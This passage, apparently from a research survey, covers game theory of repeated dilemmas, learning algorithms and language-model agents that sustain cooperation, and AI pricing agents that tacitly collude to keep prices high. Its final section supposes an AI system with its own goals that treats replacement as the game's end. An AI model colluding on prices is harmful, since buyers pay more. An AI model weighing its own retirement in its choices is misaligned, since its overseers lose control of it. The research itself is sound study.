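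Suppose that two Q-learners in the running game remember only the last round. At δ = 0.9, two different tables are consistent with themselves. The entries are discounted totals, not averages, with the value of cooperating first:

| Last round | Grim trigger | Permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 20, 12 | 9, 10 |
| **Anything else** | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |

If both players hold the first table, they keep cooperating, and if both hold the second, they defect. The estimates are right in both cases.

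*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. Under perfect monitoring, for any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the pure-action minmax, some equilibrium comes close to those payoffs if the players are patient enough and remember enough rounds. Q-learners that start near that equilibrium will stay near it with high probability. In the running game, this covers both equal cooperation and the lopsided bargain worth (1.1, 2.45).

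For learners to keep playing an equilibrium, it has to be strict, meaning that every deviation causes a loss. Otherwise, small errors in their estimates could change which action they prefer. This excludes equilibria that depend on indifference, such as generous tit-for-tat and the belief-free equilibria for private signals. With private signals, the strategies that learners can keep playing need not be equilibria in the usual sense, because players who remember only a few rounds cannot track what the others believe.

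Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a similar theorem for several methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, including gradient learning. These methods converge to the right path of play, but they may not learn the right response to histories that never occur.

Both theorems are about staying near an equilibrium. In the one for Q-learning, the learners' preferred actions match the equilibrium from the start, and the theorem bounds the probability that they ever change. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning". To support this, they would need to show that learners often start close enough to a collusive equilibrium or find their way there, but they leave the size of the regions that count as close enough to future work. Permanent defection is also a strict equilibrium, so their theorem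 allows many outcomes, as the folk theorem does.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Quentin Bertrand, Juan Duque and co-authors, 2025) proves that Q-learners with one round of memory move from permanent defection to the cooperative strategy win-stay lose-shift when the payoffs, the discount factor and the learning process meet certain conditions. This cannot happen in the running game, where win-stay lose-shift never deters cheating.

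### Exploring less when payoffs are high

A learning rule can also be designed to abandon bad equilibria more easily than good ones. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study a rule that works in long stretches of play called epochs:

1. The players keep their strategies fixed for many rounds and record what they observe.
2. Each player then decides at random whether to run a statistical test of its beliefs about the others against this record.
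3. If the beliefs fail the test, the player draws new ones at random. If they pass, it usually keeps them, but with a small probability it explores by drawing new ones anyway.
4. Each player adopts a nearly optimal reply to its beliefs, in which every action keeps some small probability.

The probability of exploring in step 3 is ξ^(f(V)), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the discounted payoff the player expects under its beliefs, and f is an increasing function with positive values. Players who expect higher payoffs therefore explore less.

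In the running game, let f convert V into an average payoff and let ξ be 0.01. Each player who passes the test then explores with probability 0.01 under permanent defection and 0.0001 under full cooperation. Under the (1.1, 2.45) bargain, the probability is about 0.006 for player 1 and 0.00001 for player 2, so any change is likely to come from player 1.

One player's exploration can end an equilibrium. Wang and Wu assume that each player can always draw some belief that leads to behaviour the others did not expect. When one does, the others' beliefs fail their tests, everyone draws again, and the players may end up in any equilibrium. How long an equilibrium lasts therefore depends on its least satisfied player. As ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all epochs in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) among the players. If f is the same for everyone, patient players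 in the running game end up near (2, 2).

Different functions favour different players. Suppose player 2's function gives half her average payoff, while player 1's gives his full average, so she explores more readily than he does at the same payoff. The rule then selects the point where his payoff is half of hers, which is about (1.2, 2.4). Whoever programs an algorithm therefore has a reason to make it explore more readily.

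Other learning rules select different equilibria. Garrido-Merchán writes that noisy independent learning tends towards the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest payoffs, and lists this among its known failures. In the choice between grim trigger and permanent defection at δ = 0.6, such learning would tend towards defection, whereas Wang and Wu's rule would favour cooperation.

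### When is collusion "inevitable"?

Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. They call collusion inevitable because every outcome that persists in the limit gives even the least profitable firm more than the lowest profit in the one-round equilibrium. If the firms have identical costs, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest that equal outputs allow. The claim depends on several conditions:

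- The firms are patient and remember enough past periods.
- After each period, all firms see a nearly accurate signal of every firm's output.
- Some combination of outputs gives every firm more than a strict equilibrium of the stage game does.
- All firms use this learning rule with the same function f, and its other parameters suit the game.
- The statistical tests make errors much more rarely than the firms explore.

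Wang and Wu prove that a collusive equilibrium exists by using a temporary punishment that lasts long enough to cancel the gain from cheating. The firms see one another's outputs almost exactly, so they can punish real deviations with few false alarms. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel could not observe one another's outputs this accurately.

Longer memory never lowers the selected value of f(V), since players who remember more can ignore the extra rounds. But it makes the rule much harder to use. A player who sees all actions in the running game and remembers ten rounds needs a belief about the other's behaviour after each of more than a million histories, and enough data to test all of them. Wang and Wu acknowledge this problem and add that the players need to know the structure of the game and coordinate their epochs. The players also have to restart the game repeatedly to collect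 data about its early rounds.

"Inevitable" therefore describes what happens in the limit when everyone adopts one carefully designed procedure. The theorem does not cover the algorithms that firms use today or estimate how long the process would take. Evidence on simpler pricing algorithms has to come from simulated markets and price data.

### Learners that influence other learners

A player who knows that its opponent is learning can try to influence what the opponent learns. Hartline reports that any reasonable learner ends up playing a best reply to a fixed strategy, which gives the other player the payoff of a leader who commits first. A player who keeps changing its behaviour can do even better against some no-regret algorithms, but not against those with no swap regret. Under this stricter standard, the learner would also not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

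A player gains nothing by committing to a single action in the running example, because the learner defects in response to either one. But a strategy with memory can give the learner a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting, as Press and Dyson's extortion strategy does against an opponent that adapts.

Opponent-shaping methods train agents to find such strategies. Jakob Foerster and co-authors published the first well-known version in 2018. In their method, an agent adjusts its strategy while taking into account how the adjustment will affect the other agent's next learning step. Two such agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas agents that ignored each other's learning mostly ended up defecting.

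Alexander Meulemans and co-authors (2025) offer an explanation of how learning agents can come to cooperate in *Multi-agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*. Agents trained against simple learners learn to extort them. When two such agents meet, the pressure each puts on the other moves both towards cooperation. These agents keep adapting, whereas two extortioners with fixed strategies would stay at a payoff of 1 each.

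In the same year, Juan Duque and co-authors proposed a simpler method called advantage alignment, which makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit the other player when their past interaction has gone well. This method also produced cooperation in social dilemmas. Kang objects that we cannot expect developers to give competing, independently built agents the same special training.

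## Do language models cooperate in repeated dilemmas, and for what reasons?

A language model can play a repeated game without special training, because the rules and the record of play fit into a prompt. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the running game, with the same payoffs, and on three other dilemmas. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before it answers. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and used neutral labels for the actions.

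In a single round of the running game, the models cooperated about 10% of the time, and GPT-4o, the oldest model, accounted for much of that cooperation. Cooperation rose to 77% in the repeated version, where the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round and showed the last three rounds.

The other dilemmas were:

- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally;
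- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more and the other whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with four other arrangements. In the first two, partners changed every round. Players saw the new partner's recent record in one, and in the other they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the third, players could let a mediator with a publicly known plan choose for them. In the running game, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone, so a player who refuses to delegate when the other does gets at most 1 instead of 2. In the fourth, players could sign a contract. For example, if the contract makes a defector pay a cooperator 2, each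 player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that universal defection scores 0 and full cooperation scores 1.

| | One round | Repetition | Partner's record | Wider records | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Running game** | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
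| **Public goods** | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| **Trust game** | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The scores measure somewhat different things in different games. In the running game and the public goods game, they equal the share of cooperative choices, because each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total payoff. In the trust game, the second player only decides how to divide a fixed total, so the score shows how often the first player invested, not how often the second shared. A single model can also score above 1 by gaining at the others' expense. With contracts, the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 1.14, while Claude averaged 0.56.

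Each combination of models played only three times under each arrangement. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions, but decisions within a game depend on one another. Tewolde and colleagues therefore rely on averages over many combinations and do not claim that results for individual match-ups are statistically significant.

They also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models with higher payoffs. All models started with equal shares of users. After 1,000 steps, the average score under repetition had risen to 0.99, almost the same as with mediators or contracts, although repetition involves no binding commitments. In single rounds it had fallen to 0.02. But the calculation reuses the payoffs from the original matches, and no model changes how it plays. It also leaves out new models designed to exploit the survivors, which make cooperation unstable in many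 evolutionary models.

### Does the length of the future matter?

If the models cooperate because of future payoffs, the chance of another round (δ) should matter, but it had little effect in the running game. With three rounds visible, the average payoff was 1.86 at δ = 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. At δ = 0.8, the average was 1.85 with either two or four rounds visible. According to Tewolde and colleagues, earlier studies had also found that memory length (Fontana and co-authors, 2025) and δ (Pal and co-authors, 2026) made little difference.

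These results are still compatible with cooperation based on incentives. All the tested values of δ are above both the equilibrium threshold of 1/2 and the risk-dominance threshold of 2/3. A player who is confident that the other uses grim trigger should cooperate at all of them. A less confident player should respond to δ, because the minimum probability of grim trigger that makes cooperation worthwhile falls from 43% at δ = 0.7 to 11% at δ = 0.9. The models may have been confident, or they may have ignored δ. A test at δ = 0.3, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, could distinguish these explanations.

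The difference between the models' play in single and repeated games does not show that they compared payoffs either. Textbooks teach that players should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma and that tit-for-tat does well in a repeated one, and the models could have been following those two lessons.

The models' scores across the games do not match the incentives well. Under grim trigger, full cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 in the trust game. Yet the models scored much lower in the traveller's dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is easier for the models because it is simple or appears often in their training text. Neutral labels would not prevent a model from recognising its payoffs.

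GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game, even when it was repeated. This game is also well known, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Each player in it has to rely on two others, and the earlier experiments with people suggest that this makes cooperation riskier. But the models also often defected in the first round of the repeated traveller's dilemma, which has only two players, so group size does not explain that result.

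The models' explanations mostly refer to incentives. GPT-5.2 sorted their written reasoning into 15 categories, and the most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. In the repeated games, the models also often mentioned trust or influencing the other player. But the written reasons may not have produced the choices. Under repetition, the Gemini version that gave no reasons scored 0.65, about the same as the 0.63 scored by the version that reasoned.

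In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found a stronger response to wording. They had small open models play 30 rounds against programs that used generous or extortionate strategies of the kind Press and Dyson described. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, while models trained to reason tended to pursue immediate gains. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds led several reasoning models to cooperate more conditionally. The reminder did not change the payoffs, so these models seem able to take the future into account but do not always do so unprompted.

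### When partners change

In the running game, cooperation fell from 77% to 41% when players had a new partner each round instead of a fixed one, even though they could see the new partner's record. It fell to 36% when they could also see the records of earlier partners. In theory, the extra information should help players distinguish justified punishment from cheating. But the models could see only three rounds, so they could not trace anyone's standing back to the start and lacked some of the information needed to follow a norm based on that distinction.

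The models' use of the records also gave partners little reason to protect their reputations. The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

Cooperation did not increase when the game was more likely to continue, although a good reputation should then be worth more. When players saw only the partner's own record, cooperation fell from 54% at δ = 0.7 to 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. With the wider records, it was 47%, 36% and 41% at the same values of δ. These figures come from few repetitions, but they don't support the idea that the models were weighing the future value of a reputation.

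Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found almost no common response to changing partners. They compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. The evidence is weak because the prompt told the models that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to calculate. The changing opponents also had no memory, so they could not punish a defection.

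### When the last round is known

It is easier to test whether models cooperate for the sake of future payoffs when they know which round is the last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, mainly prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which the models knew the number of rounds in advance. The prompts contained the rules, the full history and a question about the next move, a format that Akata and co-authors had used for repeated games.

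Three models showed very different patterns over ten rounds:

- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth.
- Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

Gemini stopped cooperating exactly when the other player could no longer respond, which is the best evidence in these studies for cooperation based on incentives. A player using full backward induction would have stopped much earlier, but David Kreps and co-authors showed in the 1980s that rational players may cooperate until near the end if each thinks the other might be committed to reciprocating. GPT-5 Nano's behaviour matches backward induction, but a model that treated every round as a separate game would behave the same way.

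Future payoffs cannot explain why Opus cooperated in the last round. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may simply not apply backward induction. Its last-round cooperation rate of 57% probably also reflects its opponents. Opus played only against programs, some of which always defect, and it cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated but only 4.5% after a defection. Its last-round rate with cooperative partners may therefore have been well above 57%.

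This appears to conflict with *CoopEval*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected almost every time in single rounds. The *CoopEval* prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points, while Affonso's example prompt gives the rules and payoffs but no goal. A last round that follows nine rounds of cooperation also differs from a single meeting with a stranger. Neither study varied these features separately, so it is unclear which matters.

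Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6. These rates are not fully comparable, because the nine largest models played programs once per game, while the smaller ones also played each other. Rates also changed sharply between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. These changes give little reason to expect the models released since then to behave like their predecessors.

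### The same game in different numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the equilibria or any of the thresholds for δ. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that this scaling did change how some language models played. GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size, while Mistral Large tended to defect more when they were larger.

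Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, repeated the test with five newer models, ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000 and five languages. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, 10,000 games in all. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, stated the payoffs as penalties and told each player to be either "cooperative" or "selfish".

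The second column below shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher its cooperation rate was when it was told to be cooperative than when it was told to be selfish.

| | Cooperation across scales | Effect of "cooperative", penalties up to 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
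| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

The size of the penalties affected every model, but not in the same direction. Grok mostly defected when penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were large, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as penalties grew. Within each model, the size of the effect varied by a factor of about two across languages. Part of this variation may come from the prompts, since the Arabic and Chinese versions stated penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

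With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Han and colleagues do not identify a cause, but models would produce this pattern if they mistook the penalties for rewards. At the basic scale, each player's penalty is 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator 10. Read as rewards, these numbers still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two actions reversed. A selfish player gets more from the action recorded as cooperation, although both players would do better if both chose the one recorded as defection.

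When Claude 3.5 Haiku played in Vietnamese with small penalties, it seemed to be maximising them, so Huynh and colleagues suspected such a mistake. If the newer models made the same mistake, some of the cooperation in the table was intended as defection.

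## When do pricing algorithms keep prices high by punishing price cuts?

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and every buyer chooses the cheapest. If all the firms charge the monopoly price, each gets 1/n of the monopoly profit. A firm that charges slightly less gets nearly all of it for one period. The others can respond by selling at cost forever, which is an equilibrium of the one-round game and leaves nobody any profit. With the monopoly profit set to 1, this threat sustains the high price if

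1/n ≥ 1 − δ,

which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten firms need 0.9.

Cooperation between the firms harms the buyers. The folk theorems cover only the players' payoffs, and this game includes buyers only as demand, not as players. An outcome that is efficient for the firms can therefore cost buyers more than the firms gain.

### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

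*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learning algorithms that set prices in a simulated market. Later studies have mostly reused the two-firm version of this market, in which the products differ slightly, so a cheaper firm attracts many but not all of its rival's customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. In the one-round equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each firm, and the share of potential buyers who buy nothing would rise from 6% to 27%.

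If its rival charges 1.92, a firm maximizes its one-period profit by cutting its own price to about 1.66, which earns it 0.412. Grim trigger can therefore sustain the monopoly price at any δ above about 0.39, and the algorithms used a δ of 0.95.

The pricing algorithms studied by Calvano and colleagues consistently learned to charge supracompetitive prices (above the one-round equilibrium price) without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation. A 2021 follow-up by the same team made competitors' actions harder to observe, as in Green and Porter's cartel. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) report in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* that this weakened collusion only modestly.

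Researchers can test whether a threat supports a high price by letting the algorithms settle, forcing one to cut its price for a single period, and then letting both continue. The threat works if the rival responds with lower prices and the forced cut loses more profit than it gains. Researchers can't tell this from the settled prices alone, because a successful threat never has to be carried out.

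### Punishment or failure to learn?

High prices can also persist because the algorithms never learn that undercutting is profitable. Suppose two Q-learners in the running game start with a value of 0 for every action and happen to cooperate throughout their experimental phase. At δ = 0.9, their estimate for cooperating rises towards 20, while their estimate for defecting stays at 0 because they have never tried it. Once they stop experimenting, they cooperate forever, even though defecting in every round would bring 30 against a partner who never retaliates.

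Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen with positive probability for any number of Q-learning firms. Their proof considers a single path on which every firm charges the high price in every experimental period, so the probability it guarantees may be very small. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance in the experimental phase can determine the outcome. With other learned tables, the firms play grim trigger and do punish price cuts.

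In a 2023 paper, Calvano and co-authors called collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious if the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued the same year that insufficient exploration explains many seemingly collusive results.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer kind of learning algorithm that can choose any price within a range and generalises from each observation to nearby prices. In 36% of the deviations he tested, the learned punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the other cases where prices were high, a cut was typically profitable, but only by hundredths of a percent. Most of these high prices were therefore only approximate equilibria.

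Frick's algorithms needed about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for the original Q-learners. If prices change every hour, that is about six years instead of 114. Q-learning is slow partly because the learner has to try every price in every situation, and it cannot learn that cheating leads to punishment while its rival is choosing prices at random.

Firms could avoid this delay by training their algorithms in advance, but an algorithm trained with one partner may do badly with another. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) paired separately trained algorithms for a limited number of rounds and asked which starting policies and learning rates a firm would choose. When the firms had equal costs, some equilibria of this choice led to collusion. Collusion was much weaker when costs were unequal or when Q-learners played for a shorter time. Luo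 and colleagues found no credible threats in any pair of trained policies they examined, so even the collusive outcomes seem not to have depended on punishments that the firms would want to carry out.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without being trained for a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in the market described above. Each copy received the history of the last 100 periods and its own notes, but not the demand function. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

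One version of the prompt repeated that profit came first, and another included the point that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. The version that stressed profit led to higher prices, with total profits close to the monopoly level. With the other version, prices averaged 1.69 at the end.

Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, and each firm gained about 43% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit.

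To study why the models set the prices they did, researchers reset finished runs to an earlier period and replaced one model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set a price 0.039 higher on average. Replacing the notes with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. So expecting retaliation makes these models less likely to cut prices, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their original plans mentioned a price war.

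The evidence that the models retaliate is weaker. With the profit-focused prompt, a model lowered its price by about 1 cent after its rival had charged 10 cents less, and by about 2 cents in total over the following periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. But a firm that chose its best one-period reply to the rival's last price, with no intent to punish, would lower its own by about 4 cents. A 2-cent reaction would also be too small to deter a price cut. Starting from the monopoly price, a firm that charges 10 cents less for one period gains about 0.043 and would lose only about 0.010 afterwards. The 2-cent figure is an average, so the models may react more strongly to large cuts. They may also avoid price cuts because they predict a price war that would never come, and a model that doesn't cut its price can't test that prediction.

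Patience had little effect on prices in this experiment. Telling the models that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit left the average price at 1.69, although they wrote about price wars more often.

### Unequal sellers, and more of them

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, did find that patience raised prices when the prompt gave the discount factor, δ, as a number. They used a small open model from DeepSeek in the same market, with ten runs per treatment. Two sellers with a δ of 0.95 raised prices 22% above the competitive level, while two with a δ of 0 did not raise them.

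With one patient seller and one seller with a δ of 0, prices were 10% above the competitive level. A trigger strategy cannot explain this, because a seller with a δ of 0 gives no weight to future punishment. Price leadership explains part of it. In a typical run, the patient seller held its price at about 1.65, and the best one-period reply to that is about 1.55, which is above the competitive price of 1.47.

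Giving only one seller access to its rival's past prices reduced the increase to 7%. The other seller had only its own results to learn from and, in a typical run, kept its price steady at about 1.60. The better-informed seller responded by settling at 1.55.

Keppo and colleagues also report that more sellers make collusion harder, but they compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so the table also shows the increase over each group's own competitive price, calculated from the same demand model.

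| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Reported increase | Increase over own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| **3** | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| **4** | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| **5** | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, which is also a round number. Collusion was weaker with five sellers. They did not settle on a common price within 1,000 periods, but even the lowest of their final prices averaged 15% above their competitive level.

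The effect of differences between sellers also depends on the language model. With GPT-5-mini, prices were still 36% above the competitive level when sellers differed in patience and 42% above it when they differed in information. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 2.31, which is well above the monopoly price and 57% above the competitive price. Each earns about 0.239 at that price, hardly more than under competition, so the price looks more like poor optimisation than successful collusion.

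### Markets with several different models

Competing firms may buy their pricing tools from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied markets with four sellers run by cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. He tested markets with one model, two models or all four, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods.

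When all sellers used the same model, they gained 79% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. With GPT, they gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Adding Gemini, which started with the highest prices, made markets more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, while adding Claude made them less collusive than expected. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

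Gemini raised prices in mixed markets but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because they charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five. High prices in these markets therefore do not seem to require consistent punishment. They last as long as the price leader doesn't cut its price in response to small undercuts and the followers keep their undercuts small.

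Whether language models keep prices high also depends on how firms use them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Models could keep prices high when they saw the full history of prices and chose one price per period. Other models saw only summaries and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods. These moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. Most conventional learning algorithms also ended up there, although some needed up to ten million periods.

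### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study, by Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024), covers German petrol stations. Frick reports that average margins rose by almost a third when a station and its nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. The increase took a couple of years.

One would expect this if the algorithms had to learn to collude. But the study measures margins, not responses to forced price cuts, so it cannot show that punishment kept margins high. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in 2023 that prices can rise for all sellers just because one has technology that lets it change prices faster than the others.

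Newer evidence covers more industries but is less informative about collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has risen more than tenfold since 2010. Markups could also grow without collusion, because the software is better at estimating what customers will pay.

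### Can regulators bring prices down?

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. Without the remedies, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused prompt and 29% of runs with the prompt that mentioned undercutting.

Warning the models in the prompt reduced the price increase but did not eliminate it. Deducting expected damages from their profits brought prices close to the competitive level. These damages grow with the overcharge, so a firm can reduce them by charging less, whereas a fixed fine would give a firm that is already colluding no reason to lower its price. Adding a seller that chose its prices at random had the strongest effect. Prompting had a much larger effect when Keppo and colleagues instructed two patient copies of GPT-5-mini not to collude.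 The price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, almost down to cost, so a warning that works with one model may do little with another.

Sivachandran and Paleja instead change how Q-learners are rewarded. Their method compares how an algorithm acts after a rival cooperates and after a rival defects, then subtracts a penalty from its reward in proportion to the difference. In the running game, the difference is 1 for tit-for-tat, 5/9 for generous tit-for-tat, which forgives 4/9 of defections, and 0 for a player who always defects. They prove that a large enough penalty prevents collusion based on punishment from being a stable result of learning. In simulations, the method substantially reduced collusion.

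But a player who always cooperates also has a difference of 0, so the penalty does not affect firms whose prices are high because they never learned to undercut. Sivachandran and Paleja add a second component meant to steer learning towards the competitive price, but they have no proof that it works. The penalty could also discourage ordinary competition, since a firm often has good reason to lower its price when a rival does.

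### What the law covers and what an audit could find

Lee points out that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and concerted practices. Firms whose algorithms independently learn to keep prices high have not clearly done any of these things, and they may not know what their algorithms have learned.

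A legal case is easier to bring when firms share information. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases. Keppo and colleagues say the case targets information-sharing, and they think their result on unequal information supports the theory behind it. The case does not settle how the law treats sellers whose algorithms use only public prices.

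Regulators could also audit prices after the fact, as Jason Hartline and co-authors have proposed. The audit could measure a firm's regret, which is the extra profit it would have earned by charging the best fixed price. In the two-firm market, neither firm has any regret when both charge the competitive price of 1.47. If both charge 1.92, either firm could have earned 0.412 instead of 0.337 by charging less while the other stayed at 1.92, so its regret is about 22% of its profit.

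The auditor needs a good estimate of how many customers a lower price would have attracted, but doesn't need to read the algorithm or prove intent. The auditor's choice of standard also matters. Bichler and colleagues point out that in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, firms can keep prices high without any regret of this kind. If they also meet the stricter standard of no swap regret, their profits fall almost to zero.

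Regret does not show why a firm failed to cut its price. A firm that feared retaliation and one that never learned to undercut could have the same regret. A regulator concerned only with high prices could act against both, but the audit alone would not give a court evidence of an agreement.

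## Which assumptions of the theorems hold for long-lived AI systems?

The folk theorems are about players who stay in the game, remember what happened, find out what the others do and can respond to it. Firms and states fit this description fairly well, but AI systems may not, because their owners can retire, reset, copy or retrain them. Whether the theorems apply therefore depends largely on how people run these systems.

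### Whose payoff counts after a model's retirement?

A firm's pricing software carries out a strategy, but the firm receives the profits. The firm is still the player if it replaces the software, so the firm's patience is what matters. But if an AI system has goals of its own and its replacement will not share them, being replaced is like the end of the game for that system.

Suppose such a system gives the next round's payoff a weight of 0.99 but faces a 50% chance of replacement after each round. Its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, just below the threshold of 1/2 in the running game. Against grim trigger, it would average 2.01 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

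With the same patience, cooperation can be sustained at any replacement risk up to about 49% per round. A model that plays once a day and stays in service for an average of one year faces a risk of about 0.3% per round. If it played once a year instead, it would probably be replaced before the second round.

A retirement date that everyone knows can undermine cooperation more than a high risk of replacement. If two models both retire after round 1,000 and nothing carries over to their successors, backward induction leads them to defect from the start.

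### Successors that inherit the record

Staggered retirements can prevent this unravelling. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves a folk theorem for organisations whose members stay for a limited time and overlap. If the members stay and overlap for long enough, they can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome, whatever the stage game. *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games* (Smith, 1992) studies the same kind of game.

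For example, suppose each model in the running game serves for 20 rounds and values them all equally, and one of the two retires every ten rounds. Both cooperate, except that a retiring model defects in its last round while the other still cooperates. If a model breaks these rules, it and its partners defect until it retires.

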